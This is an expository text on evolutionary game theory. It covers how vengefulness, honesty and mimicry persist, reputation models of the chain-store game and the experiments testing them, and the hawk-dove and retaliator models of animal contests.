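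If half the population is honest, one in ten people who look dishonest is actually honest. Trusting such a person brings 0.45 on average, so the guarded deal is better. If 90 percent are honest, half of those who look dishonest are honest, and trusting them brings 2.25 on average, more than the guarded deal. Honest people therefore stop heeding their impressions once about 72 percent of the population is honest in this example. Above that share, cheats do better than honest people. Below it, they do worse unless honest people are very rare.

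Scrutiny has the same effect when it takes time or effort. Suppose first impressions reveal nothing, but an honest person can give up 0.1 units of payoff to learn a partner's type for certain.

| Honest share | Honest person who checks | Honest person who doesn't | Cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.65 | 2.25 | 1.00, if every honest person checks |
| 90% | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.05, if 15% of them check |
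| 95% | 4.23 | 4.28 | 4.80, if none of them checks |

The population settles at 90 percent honest, because honest people check when cheats are common and stop when cheats are rare. If a check lowered the checker's payoff by 0.2, the honest share would be 80 percent. Frank uses this to explain why both types exist, and why a society will have more cheats when character is harder to judge. He adds that a reputation for never forgiving also helps, because it deters cheats.

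Honest people still die out in this example if they make up less than about 3 percent of the population, because they keep spending resources on checking others and rarely find anyone to cooperate with.

### The Viceroy problem

Cheats survive in Frank's model because honest people sometimes fail to look closely, but the model has no mimics, meaning cheats who look exactly like honest people. Biologists call a trait like the visible honesty in Frank's model a green beard, after a fanciful example in which people with green beards recognize and help one another, and nobody else can grow one. Friedman and Singh object that the green-beard solution ignores mimics.

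In the trust game, a materialist can gain by mimicking an avenger. In the earlier example, with v = 2, c = 0.5 and trembles one time in twenty, a materialist who is recognizable as a materialist opts out and gets 0. A materialist whom everyone takes for an avenger averages 0.90, compared with 0.80 for a visible avenger. Friedman and Singh consider gains like these irresistible in evolutionary terms.

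Others keep cooperating with Selves who show the sign of vengefulness as long as more than a quarter of those Selves are avengers. If mimics start as one in a hundred of the Selves who show the sign, they reach three quarters after about 57 generations under the replicator dynamics, and the sign then has no value to either avengers or mimics.

Friedman and Singh call this the Viceroy problem, after a butterfly. Monarch butterflies feed on toxic milkweed, which makes them taste foul, and their bright markings help birds avoid them. The Viceroy, an unrelated species, has evolved almost identical markings and, in Friedman and Singh's telling, gets the Monarch's protection without the burden of a toxic diet. In trust game terms, a butterfly that flies about freely is trusting, and a bird that attacks it is defecting.

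Once Viceroys are common, hungry birds start sampling butterflies and spitting out the bad-tasting ones, which keeps Viceroys from taking over. Both species can then coexist, as long as Monarchs survive being spat out. If they don't, Monarchs might migrate ahead of the Viceroys, or the Viceroys might become unpalatable too. Friedman and Singh found the field evidence for all three outcomes inconclusive.

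### Moving the problem from faces to groups

In 2004, Friedman and Singh knew of no way to overcome mimicry in a large population without groups. Their solution relies on the small groups described earlier, whose members know each other's tempers and whose reputations guide strangers. A stranger estimates Self's vengefulness as

λ × (her group's average) + (1 − λ) × (the average of the whole population),

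plus some random error. The weight λ rises with the size of the group, presumably because strangers know more about large groups.

If λ is 0.8, her group's average vengefulness is 2 and the population's is 0.5, a stranger expects hers to be 1.7 regardless of how fierce she looks. Looking fierce therefore gains her nothing, but she can still cheat her own group. If the group has 50 members and she secretly stops taking revenge, the stranger's estimate falls by only 0.032, and she saves 0.1 per encounter. The group must prevent this through the status penalties described earlier, which work only if members can watch each other, and this limits the group's size.

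Outsiders can also pretend to belong. Friedman and Singh give the example of Indian villages, where codes of dress and bodily decoration keep lower castes from passing as higher ones, and a high caste may be willing to punish those who try. In towns the codes are hard to enforce, and people claim a higher caste more often. Mimicry therefore remains possible under the group solution, which replaces a sign that any individual might copy with one that a whole group has reason to defend. The solution is less effective among anonymous strangers.

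### Signs and mimics in pursuit of each other

Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson made the general version of this objection in 2011, in a passage that *Coevolution of deception and preferences* quotes. They point out that evolution produced both the signals usually said to give people's feelings away, such as tightened lips or flashing eyes, and the connection between those signals and the feelings. "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible," they write, since animals mimic each other and some people make a living by misleading others about their intentions. They consider the indirect evolutionary approach incomplete until a single model covers the evolution of preferences, signals and reactions to signals.

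Nothing guarantees that these three would settle down together. Friedman and Singh suggest that a mimicked group may evolve new markers as the old ones lose their distinctiveness, with the mimics in pursuit. In the trust game, a cycle could run as follows:

1. Others cooperate with Selves who show some sign of vengefulness, and mimics of the sign spread.
2. Once mimics outnumber avengers by three to one, Others stop responding to it.
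3. A few avengers happen to have a new sign. Others who learn to notice it avoid a harm of 4 each time, so they do better than Others who don't.
4. Avengers with the new sign spread, until mimics acquire it as well.

Vengefulness would survive such mimicry only if new signs of vengefulness appeared, and Others learned them, faster than mimics could copy them. That seems more plausible for customs and dress, which can change within a generation, than for facial muscles.

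The ability to read people and the ability to fool them might also evolve in response to each other. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* compares this to the Red Queen effect, in which both sides must keep investing just to stay where they are. But manipulators may get ahead where the gains from cheating are large. Frank argued that investment in scrutiny should grow with the losses that cheats inflict, and by the same logic, investment in manipulation should grow with the gains from cheating.

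### When the skill of deceiving evolves too

Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin took up Robson and Samuelson's challenge in *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (final version 2019). Each player inherits a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. In some encounters, the more sophisticated player deceives the other about her own preferences and what she is about to do. In the rest, the players see each other's preferences.

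Heller and Mohlin find that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable, just as when everyone's preferences are visible. The reasoning resembles the secret-handshake argument. If the most sophisticated residents play inefficiently with each other, equally sophisticated mutants can play efficiently among themselves and copy those residents in every other encounter. Because the mutants are equally sophisticated, they recognize one another and cannot be fooled.

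Efficiency alone does not make an outcome stable, because someone may gain by deceiving people who play efficiently. Under further mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating alone is smaller than the "effective cost of deception". In the simplest case, this is the cost of the skill at deception divided by the chance that it works.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a resident who cooperates with other cooperators earns 4.5. A deceiver who persuades her that he will cooperate and then defects earns 5, a gain of 0.5. Suppose his deception works in one encounter out of four, and he cooperates in the others.

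| Cost of the skill | Average gain from using it | Effective cost | Is cooperation stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.4 | No, because 0.5 is more than 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.6 | Yes, because 0.5 is less than 0.6 |

The temptation to defect matters as much as skill at deception. If a lone defector got 6 instead of 5, the skill would have to lower a deceiver's payoff by more than 0.375 to keep deceivers out.

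In a 2015 version of Heller and Mohlin's paper, deception always worked against a less sophisticated opponent, and a single way of playing could be stable only if it was both efficient and a Nash equilibrium, which excludes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the same version, if equally sophisticated players cannot observe each other's preferences, any strict Nash equilibrium can be stable, even an inefficient one. Efficiency therefore still requires some observability, though only a "grain" of it.

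Their model uses symmetric games and allows any preferences, so it isn't specifically about revenge. In the trust game, the same reasoning gives a result more favorable to avengers. Suppose all Selves are visible avengers who average 0.80, and a materialist learns to pose as one. She earns 0.90 when the pose works. When it fails, Other would defect, so she opts out and gets 0. Even if learning to pose didn't reduce her payoff, the pose would have to work more than about eight times in nine for her to do better than the avengers.

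A failed mimic of vengefulness loses the whole benefit of being trusted, whereas a failed deceiver in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses nothing because he can still cooperate. Crude mimicry of vengefulness is therefore useless, although near-perfect mimicry still succeeds. The calculation also assumes that Others remain alert when nearly every Self they meet is an avenger, but they might not.

### Signs that are hard to fake

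Frank argues that mimics are hard to produce because a single emotion causes both the vengeful behavior and its expression. A mutation that weakened anger would then remove the glare along with the revenge, leaving no easy way to keep one without the other. On this view, the expression can be reliable without placing a special burden on the signaler.

The defense works only if the expression cannot be separated from the act it signals. If separate machinery controls the face, a mutation could preserve the expression and suppress the act, and whoever carried it would have the advantage in the trust game. Experiments can test whether faces are reliable enough. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, reported that people predicted their partners' choices better than chance but that selfish players still earned more. Frank (2005) discussed this interpretation in a reply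 also titled *Altruists with Green Beards*.

Timing is an additional problem for anger as a signal. A blush appears while someone is lying, when the listener can still walk away, but an angry face appears after a provocation. In the trust game, Other has to decide before he has given Self anything to be angry about, so he needs to know her temperament, and her present mood is a poor guide to it. The order is more favorable in bargaining, where a low offer can provoke visible anger before the deal is closed. Frank's defense therefore applies better to bargaining than to deterring a first wrong.

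### Signals that cost a false type more

A sign can also be reliable because a mimic would lose more than it gained by faking it. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* notes that Ed Hopkins argued in 2014 that costly signals of altruism may be especially valuable to people with a theory of mind, the ability to attribute preferences to others.

Hopkins's subject is altruism, but a similar requirement applies to signals of vengefulness. Being taken for an avenger is worth 0.80 per encounter to a real avenger and 0.90 to a materialist. To separate the two, a signal for a single encounter must therefore reduce an avenger's payoff by less than 0.80 and a materialist's by more than 0.90. If it reduces both payoffs equally, it cannot separate them, because any signal worth sending for an avenger is also worth sending for a materialist.

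Friedman and Singh give tattoos as an example of a hard-to-fake signal of vengefulness, since they may be too painful for people who are not tough. But tolerating pain is different from wanting revenge, so a tough but self-interested person could get a tattoo too. Friedman and Singh also note that vengeful and self-interested people may send the same signal in some circumstances.

Public revenge can reveal who is vengeful, but only when the avenger loses more fitness by taking it than she gets back. With v = 2 and c = 0.5, inflicting the harm of 4 lowers either type's material payoff by 2, but the avenger also gets satisfaction worth 2 ln 4, or about 2.77, so she is glad to do it. A materialist would do it only for the sake of later encounters. If there are one or two of these, the materialist refrains and the signal separates the types, but the avenger's later gains don't make up for her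 loss. If there are three or more, the later gains exceed the loss for both types, so materialists have a reason to imitate avengers.

### Observers who pay to find out

Observers might instead bear the cost. Friedman and Singh describe a model by Werner Güth, Hartmut Kliemt and Bezalel Peleg in which the key issue is the cost of observing a partner's true preferences. That model concerns positive reciprocity or altruism, which are indistinguishable in its game.

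In the trust game, suppose that Other can give up 0.1 of his payoff to learn for certain whether Self is vengeful, and that Self does not know whether Other has checked. If Other discovers that Self is a materialist, he gains 0.9 because he can defect safely. Checking is therefore worthwhile as long as more than one Self in nine is a materialist, so the vengeful share settles at about 89 percent. At that share, only about one Other in eighteen needs to check to reduce the materialists' payoff to the 0.80 that vengeful Selves earn.

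This requires checks that mimics cannot fool and that deduct little from the checker's payoff compared with what is at stake. If a check deducted more than about 0.68, no Other would ever check, and vengefulness would collapse as it does when it is hidden. As in Frank's model, checking also cannot eliminate mimics, because people stop checking when few mimics are left.

An honest person investigates a partner to avoid being exploited, whereas an Other who investigates Self's temper is looking for someone to exploit. This checking in effect protects avengers, because an Other who finds that Self is vengeful would rather exploit someone milder.

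Such people may be able to learn about someone's temper only by provoking it, as birds learn about butterflies by tasting them. Suppose that answering each provocation lowers an avenger's payoff by 0.5. About one Other in thirteen must then check for the two types to do equally well, and every Self's payoff is 0.76 instead of 0.80. Avengers can still persist, just as Monarchs can live alongside Viceroys if they survive being spat out. If the provocations were serious enough, avengers would lose more from being tested than they gained from being recognized.

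## Models of a reputation for toughness in repeated play

People who cannot read a stranger's temper may still know how she treated the last person who wronged her. Even someone who cares only about material gain may then take revenge to deter others in later encounters. Economists have mostly studied this idea in the case of firms that start price wars to keep competitors out.

### The chain-store game

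Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain store that operates in several markets and faces one possible competitor in each. These entrants decide in turn whether to enter, and each knows what happened in the earlier markets. If one enters, the chain store can share the market or fight. Kreps and Wilson write the payoffs in each market as follows, where a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1:

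| What happens | Entrant | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a |
| Entrant enters, chain store shares | b | 0 |
| Entrant enters, chain store fights | b − 1 | −1 |

Entry corresponds to defection in the trust game, and fighting corresponds to revenge. Suppose everyone knows that the chain store is a materialist. In the last market, it has no later entrants to deter, so it would share, and the entrant therefore enters. In the second-to-last market, a fight cannot change what happens in the last one, so the chain store would share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier market, so every entrant enters and the chain store never fights.

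*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out that, in theory, an entrant who had seen the chain store fight every earlier competitor would still expect it to share the market. Selten found this hard to believe. He called the conflict between the theory and plausible behavior the chain store paradox, and thought explaining it would take a theory of limited rationality.

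### How a small doubt deters entry

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) keep the players rational but make the entrants slightly unsure about the chain store's preferences. The store might be tough, meaning it would rather fight an entrant than share the market. One possible reason is that it enjoys being tough, which would make it similar to a vengeful type.

A materialist chain store now has a reason to fight, because sharing even once proves that it isn't tough, and every later entrant then enters. Let p be the entrant's estimate of the chance that the store is tough, and let n be the number of markets left, including the current one. Kreps and Wilson show that the entrant stays out if p is greater than bⁿ and enters if p is smaller.

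In the last market, only a tough chain store fights. Entry is profitable there if the chance of a fight is less than b, so the threshold for p is b. In earlier markets, a materialist store sometimes fights too. If p is below bⁿ⁻¹, it fights with the probability at which a fight raises the next entrant's belief that the store is tough to exactly bⁿ⁻¹. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of a fight is then p/bⁿ⁻¹, which is greater than b exactly when p is greater than bⁿ.

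Suppose that b is 0.5, the chain store has 20 markets, and entrants think there is a 1 percent chance that it is tough. Since 0.5⁷ is 0.8 percent and 0.5⁶ is 1.6 percent, an entrant stays out if at least seven markets are left. The first 14 entrants therefore stay out. The table shows what happens if the chain store then fights every entrant it meets and nobody else stays out:

| Markets left | Believed chance that it is tough | What the entrant does | Chance that it fights an entrant |
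|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 8 | 1% | Stays out | 100% |
| 7 | 1% | Stays out | 64% |
| 6 | 1% | Enters | 32% |
| 5 | 3% | Is indifferent | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | Is indifferent | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | Is indifferent | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | Is indifferent | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | Is indifferent | 50% |

A materialist chain store has to randomize near the end. If it always fought with six markets left, the next entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If it never fought, a single fight would convince everyone else that it was tough and keep them out, so it would prefer to fight. Indifferent entrants stay out with probability 1/a. By fighting, the chain store therefore loses 1 now and gains a × 1/a = 1 later on average, so it is willing either to fight or to give in.

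With a = 2, a materialist expects to earn 28 from the 20 markets, all of it from the first 14. It would earn nothing if entrants were certain that it was a materialist. Kreps and Wilson prove that this pattern of play is essentially the only sensible one, as long as a fight never makes entrants think the chain store is less tough. The chain store must also value future profit enough. With a = 2, a materialist gives in to the first entrant if it values profit in the next market at less than a third of profit in the current one.

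Milgrom and Roberts assume that every chain store that maximizes profit would rather share than fight, though some lose more by fighting than others. Entrants are unsure whether the chain store maximizes profit or follows a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing. Entrants also differ in what else they could do with their money, and some may enter even if they expect a fight. Because chain stores and entrants vary in these ways, nobody needs to randomize. A profit-maximizing chain store fights if its loss from fighting is below some limit, which falls as fewer markets remain.

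In one of Milgrom and Roberts's examples, every entrant could earn elsewhere at least 75 percent of what it would earn from unopposed entry. If there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain store follows a rule of always fighting, a store that always fights will meet at most four entrants, however many markets it has. If the chance is one in a billion, the maximum is 14. They therefore expect fights to be rare, but some do happen. Genesove and Mullin, in *Predation and its rate of return*, find that the American Sugar Refining Company priced below cost after two major waves of entry between 1887 and 1914. The price wars strengthened its reputation for willingness to fight, and their clearest effect was to let it buy competitors more cheaply.

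The chain store can deter entry even if every entrant knows its preferences. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, the first of two entrants knows that the chain store is not tough, but the chain store cannot tell whether the second entrant knows this. Fighting the first entrant would lower the chain store's payoff by 0.2. If the second entrant is unsure, the fight also keeps that entrant out, which adds 1. If the chain store thinks the second entrant is equally likely to know or be unsure, fighting gains it 0.3 on average. It would therefore fight, so the first entrant stays out despite knowing that the chain store is not tough. The backward reasoning fails unless everyone knows that the chain store is a materialist, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

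### When both sides have a reputation

The chain store has an easy task because each entrant plays only once. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single entrant who returns repeatedly and might itself be tough, meaning that it would gain from entering even if the chain store fought. The two then fight a war of attrition, in which each side hopes that the other will give in first. In a version of the game played in continuous time, the sides are evenly matched when

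p = q^((1 − b)a/b),

where q is the believed chance that the entrant is tough. With b = 0.5 and a = 2, p equals q², so a chain store with a 1 percent chance of being tough is a match for an entrant with a 10 percent chance. If the entrant's chance is only 5 percent, it gives in at the start half the time. If it is 20 percent, the chain store gives in at the start three quarters of the time. Otherwise, they fight until one side gives in or it becomes clear that both are tough.

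Deterrence requires almost no fighting when only one side has a reputation to protect. When both do, as in feuds between families in honor cultures, they may fight for a long time even if both care only about material payoffs.

### What a patient player can secure

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, extend the argument to many other games. One player stays for the whole series, and the opponents each play once but see everything that happened before. The Stackelberg strategy is the fixed action that the long-run player would most like to commit herself to. Manea, in *Reputation*, defines the payoff it brings as

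u* = max over her actions x of [min over her opponent's best responses y to x of u(x, y)].

In the chain-store game, the best commitment is to fight. An entrant who expects a fight stays out, so u* equals a.

Fudenberg and Levine prove that if opponents assign any positive probability to a type that always plays the Stackelberg strategy, the long-run player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound that approaches u* as she becomes more patient.

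The proof depends on how often opponents can be surprised. In the chain-store game with b = 0.5, an entrant enters only if it thinks a fight is at most 50 percent likely. Each fight then at least doubles the probability that entrants assign to the chain store being a type that always fights. Starting from 1 percent, that probability reaches at least 64 percent after six fights, and nobody enters after that. A chain store that always fights loses 1 in each of at most six markets and earns a in each of the others. With a = 2, its average payoff is at least 1.82 if each market matters 99 percent as much as the one before, and at least 0.59 if each matters 90 percent as much.

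An endless series of markets has many equilibria if there are no tough types. Milgrom and Roberts describe one in which the threat of a fight keeps everyone out, and another in which everyone enters and the chain store always shares. Fudenberg and Levine's result rules out the equilibrium with sharing for a patient chain store, as long as entrants think it might be a type that always fights.

The theorem applies directly to games in which both sides move at the same time. If they move in turn, an opponent's choice may prevent others from seeing what the long-run player would have done. For example, customers who never buy from a seller cannot find out whether he is honest. This matters little in the chain-store game, because entrants who stay out are already doing what the chain store wants.

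### Why imitators help, and why real toughness still loses

Mimics who merely look vengeful can destroy a signal of vengefulness. But when entrants see past actions instead of preferences, a materialist chain store can imitate a tough one only by fighting, and its fights deter entrants just as well. Real toughness can therefore be rare, as long as entrants think it is possible.

But this also means that a real taste for fighting gives its owner no advantage, so reputation can explain why materialists take revenge but not why anyone would enjoy it. In the example with 20 markets, a tough chain store deters the same 14 entrants as a materialist. The materialist can do as well as the tough store until the last market, and then do better by sharing. With a = 2, the tough store has to fight in that market about 66 percent of the time, so it earns a material payoff of 27.34, compared with 28 for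 the materialist. If such firms reproduced in proportion to their profits, tough ones would slowly die out. Each time their share halved, one fewer entrant would be deterred, and if entrants eventually learned that no tough firms were left, deterrence would collapse.

Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, offer one explanation of where tough types come from. They build on models such as Abreu and Gul's (2000) *Bargaining and Reputation*, in which some bargainers stubbornly stick to one demand and rational bargainers may imitate them. Abreu and Sethi let evolution determine how many stubborn types there are, and assume that being rational slightly lowers fitness because it requires more sophistication. They show that a population can then be stable only if it includes some stubborn types, however small this penalty is.

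As in the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, a newcomer who mechanically copies the rational players avoids the penalty. A similar penalty for sophistication could protect tough chain stores. If more than half of all chain stores were tough and b were 0.5, nobody would ever enter, so tough ones would never have to fight. Any penalty would then leave materialists worse off than tough ones. It would help the first few tough chain stores only if it exceeded the 0.66 they lose in the last market.

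Stubborn types can survive even when they don't benefit the population. The working-paper version, *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, finds stable outcomes ranging from immediate agreement to bargainers wasting everything they could have shared. Stubborn types are most common when bargainers waste either almost nothing or almost everything.

Results like these also depend on which stubborn types the model allows. In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2022) lets these types choose their initial demands and finds that a rational bargainer could then end up with any feasible payoff if stubborn types are rare. Kreps and Wilson had similarly suspected that a suitable choice of small doubts could produce almost any result, and that game theory could not be used to determine which doubts were right.

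### Experiments on reputation

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested the theory with a lending game, where the reputation at stake was for honesty. In each of eight rounds, a lender decided whether to lend, and a borrower who received the money then repaid or kept it. Most borrowers had a financial incentive to keep it, but a few earned more by repaying. After many repetitions, people played roughly as the theory predicts, except that borrowers with an incentive to cheat repaid more often and for longer than predicted. This makes sense if lenders thought an extra 17 percent of borrowers would want to repay for reasons of their own.

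Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behavior moved in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, and lenders' extra beliefs could not explain this.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game itself, with eight entrants in a row. Materialist chain stores often fought early entrants, even when the experimenters had not created any tough ones. This is hard to reconcile with Selten's backward reasoning, but the results also contradicted several of Kreps and Wilson's predictions. Half of the inexperienced materialists who had not yet given in still fought in the second-to-last market.

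*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) used the same payoffs with Princeton students and compared series of four and eight entrants. One chain store in three was tough. A materialist earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 for sharing with an entrant and 70 for fighting one. Each chain store chose its response before learning whether the entrant had entered, so the researchers could also see how it would have responded to entrants who stayed out.

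In theory, a materialist facing eight entrants should always fight the first three, who should therefore stay out. With only four entrants, the materialist should sometimes give in from the start, and about 36 percent of entrants should enter. In practice, more than 80 percent of first entrants entered in the four-entrant game, and the rate in the eight-entrant game was not significantly different. Entering made sense, because most materialists gave in to the first entrant. Contrary to the theory, materialists facing eight entrants fought the first one less often than those facing four, by 24 percentage points.

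Reputations did form later in the series. Materialists who had not given in fought the middle entrants more often, and from the third market on, entrants tended to avoid them. With practice, materialists fought early entrants more often, but about half still gave in to the first entrant in the fourth repetition of the eight-entrant game.

Participants varied widely around these averages. Many materialists either gave in nearly every time or fought nearly every time. Some of those who gave in explained afterward that sharing earned the most points, which is true only of a single market. In a follow-up experiment with a single entrant, materialists chose to fight only 8 percent of the time, which suggests that few had fought for the sake of fighting. One participant advised fighting the first three entrants and giving in to the fourth, when "no one's going to see the results of your action."

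## Simulated animal contests and the retaliator strategy

A chain store fights so that later entrants will hear about it. Biologists faced the related puzzle of why animals that may know nothing of each other's past hold back when they fight. Male snakes of many species wrestle over mates without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers but don't attack when a rival turns and exposes its side. The accepted explanation was that deadly fighting would threaten the survival of the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) doubted that selection for the good of the species could explain so much restraint, and asked whether it could benefit the individual animal.

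George Price had the idea that retaliation might explain it. *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005) recounts that Maynard Smith reviewed a manuscript of Price's that was too long for *Nature*, and later found that Price had never published it. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, think Price took the idea from Cold War theories of deterrence such as Schelling's.

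### The 1973 simulation

In the simulation, two animals take turns to use conventional tactics, use dangerous tactics or retreat. Each dangerous move has a one-in-ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and an injured animal always retreats. Animals inherit one of five strategies and remember nothing from earlier contests:

- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and flees from any opponent that does.
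- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics, until it suffers an injury or its opponent retreats.
- Bully attacks opponents that do not fight back and retreats from those that keep doing so.
- Retaliator displays peacefully and escalates only if its opponent attacks.
- Prober-Retaliator acts like Retaliator, but one time in twenty it attacks without provocation. It keeps attacking if the opponent does not hit back, and otherwise returns to peaceful display.

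A win is worth 60, a serious injury −100 and a scratch −2. Uninjured animals also get up to 20 for saving time if the contest is short. Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. Each row of the table gives the average payoffs against one kind of opponent:

| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
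|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Each row therefore shows which strategies would do well in a population made up almost entirely of that opponent. A population of hawks would not last, because a mouse in it earns 19.5 while a hawk loses 19.5. A population of mice would not last either, because a hawk or bully in it earns 80. In a population of retaliators, no other strategy earns more than the 29 that retaliators earn. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was evolutionarily stable, and that restraint could therefore evolve because it benefits the individual.

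They expected this result to hold under moderate changes in the numbers, but not large ones. If a single dangerous move caused serious injury nine times in ten, whoever struck first would usually win, and Hawk would be stable. Hawk would also do best if retreating unhurt were as bad as a serious injury, as it might be for an animal that fights only once in its life.

### Hawks, doves and retaliators

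Later work mostly uses a simpler model, the hawk-dove game, which people often wrongly credit to the 1973 paper. London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games* describes it in a review of Maynard Smith's 1982 book. A hawk fights dangerously, while a dove fights only in ritual form and retreats from a hawk. Suppose the prize is worth V and the loser of a dangerous fight also suffers an injury that costs it C. Adding retaliators gives these payoffs to the animal on the left, with the values for V = 2 and C = 4 in parentheses:

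| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 (−1) | V (2) | (V − C)/2 (−1) |
| Dove | 0 (0) | V/2 (1) | V/2 (1) |
| Retaliator | (V − C)/2 (−1) | V/2 (1) | V/2 (1) |

Without retaliators, hawks do well when they are rare and badly when they are common. *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2016) gives the rate at which their share z changes as

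(C/2)z(1 − z)(V/C − z).

The share therefore settles at V/C, which is one half here. Everyone then earns 0.5, although doves alone would earn 1 each.

Retaliators can prevent this loss. In a population of retaliators everyone earns 1, and a lone hawk earns −1 because every opponent fights back. But a dove among retaliators also earns 1, because the two behave identically when no hawks are around. The share of doves can therefore drift upward, just as cooperators who never punish can become more common in a group that depends on enforcement.

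If doves make up a share d of such a population, a hawk earns dV + (1 − d)(V − C)/2, while everyone else earns V/2. The hawk does better when

d > C/(V + C),

which is two thirds in the example. Once hawks have entered, they also speed the retaliators' decline, because a dove gets 0 from a hawk and a retaliator gets −1. The population ends up half hawks and half doves. A retaliator there would earn 0 while the others earn 0.5, so retaliation cannot return.

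Hawks bring this outcome closer even when they fail to spread. If hawks appear as 1 percent of a population of nearly pure retaliators and then die out, the ratio of doves to retaliators rises by about half a percent. If doves make up 60 percent of the population, the same share of hawks raises the ratio by nearly 6 percent, because the hawks take longer to disappear. Doves benefit from the retaliators' fights without fighting themselves, just as forgiving Selves benefit from avengers when vengefulness is hidden.

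### Corrections to the original result

The 1973 simulation has the same flaw. Mice and retaliators earn 29 against themselves and each other, so Retaliator fails the tie-breaking condition in Maynard Smith and Price's definition of evolutionary stability, given in the same paper. They noted that Mouse did equally well, and that Prober-Retaliator would replace Retaliator as the main type if mice exceeded 7 percent of the population. J. S. Gale and L. J. Eaves challenged the result in 1975, and Leimar and McNamara recall that the numerical correctness of the paper's conclusion was soon questioned.

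The stability of retaliators depends on a tie, so very small changes in payoffs can decide it. *Evolutionary games under incompetence* (2017) therefore calls this version of the game non-robust. If retaliators are slightly more persistent and win 55 percent of their peaceful contests with doves, a dove earns 0.9 among retaliators, who earn 1 among themselves. Doves can then no longer drift in, and retaliators are stable. But the mix of hawks and doves is also stable, so the outcome depends on the population's starting mix of strategies.

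Suppose instead that retaliators win only half of these contests, but each one mistakes a display for an attack one time in a hundred. Two retaliators then occasionally fight, and they average 0.96 against each other. A dove runs away when a retaliator attacks it by mistake, so it averages 0.99 against retaliators. Doves therefore spread until they make up three quarters of the population, where retaliators' gains from mistakenly attacking doves offset their losses from fighting each other. That is above the two-thirds threshold, so hawks can invade. Rare mistakes of this kind push doves past the threshold whenever C is greater than V.

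*Evolutionary games under incompetence* considers errors more generally by letting animals intend one behavior but carry out another. When such errors are common, Hawk is stable. As the animals become more competent, doves and retaliators can compete successfully.

Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* reports a similar weakness in a game with four strategies, including Bully. Retaliator is the best strategy, but it attracts the population only weakly. Adjusting the payoffs to remove the ties makes Retaliator properly stable, but also creates a second stable population of hawks and bullies, which Zeeman connects to the evolution of pecking orders.

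The 1973 table already contains such a rival. In a population of about 58 percent hawks and 42 percent bullies, both types score 20.4 on average. A mouse would score 19.5, a prober-retaliator 13.6 and a retaliator 11.4, so none could invade. Retaliators do badly there partly because they wait for the first blow. Against a bully, a retaliator scores 57.1 and a hawk 74.6.

*Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies* (Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues, 1981) applied the replicator dynamics to all five strategies. Every mixture of mice and retaliators is a resting point, so random fluctuations can shift the proportions until hawks, bullies or probers can invade. When the value of the prize outweighs the harm from an injury, the population may then return to retaliators and repeat the cycle. If the prize is worth less than the time spent competing for it, a mixture of bullies and retaliators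 is fully stable.

### Retaliation in real animals

Leimar and McNamara conclude from fifty years of research that whether animals hold back depends more on how much future reproduction they risk by fighting than on the threat of retaliation. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, even though their rivals can hit back, because only one queen can inherit the colony and retreating would gain her nothing. Male fig wasps also fight dangerously, and their injuries are worse in species where fewer females emerge in a fig.

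The hawk-dove game shows that restraint doesn't require retaliators. If winning the prize adds 2 to an animal's payoff and an injury subtracts 50, hawks settle at 4 percent of the population, and two hawks meet in fewer than one contest in 600. Nearly every contest is then peaceful, although no animal retaliates.

Animals also adjust to their opponents in ways the five strategies do not allow. Geoff Parker accepted the retaliator but argued in 1974 that peaceful contests let animals find out who would win a dangerous fight. Red deer, for example, roar at each other and walk side by side before they lock antlers. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), Maynard Smith and Parker analysed contests between opponents that differ and found that a visible difference can usually settle them without escalation.

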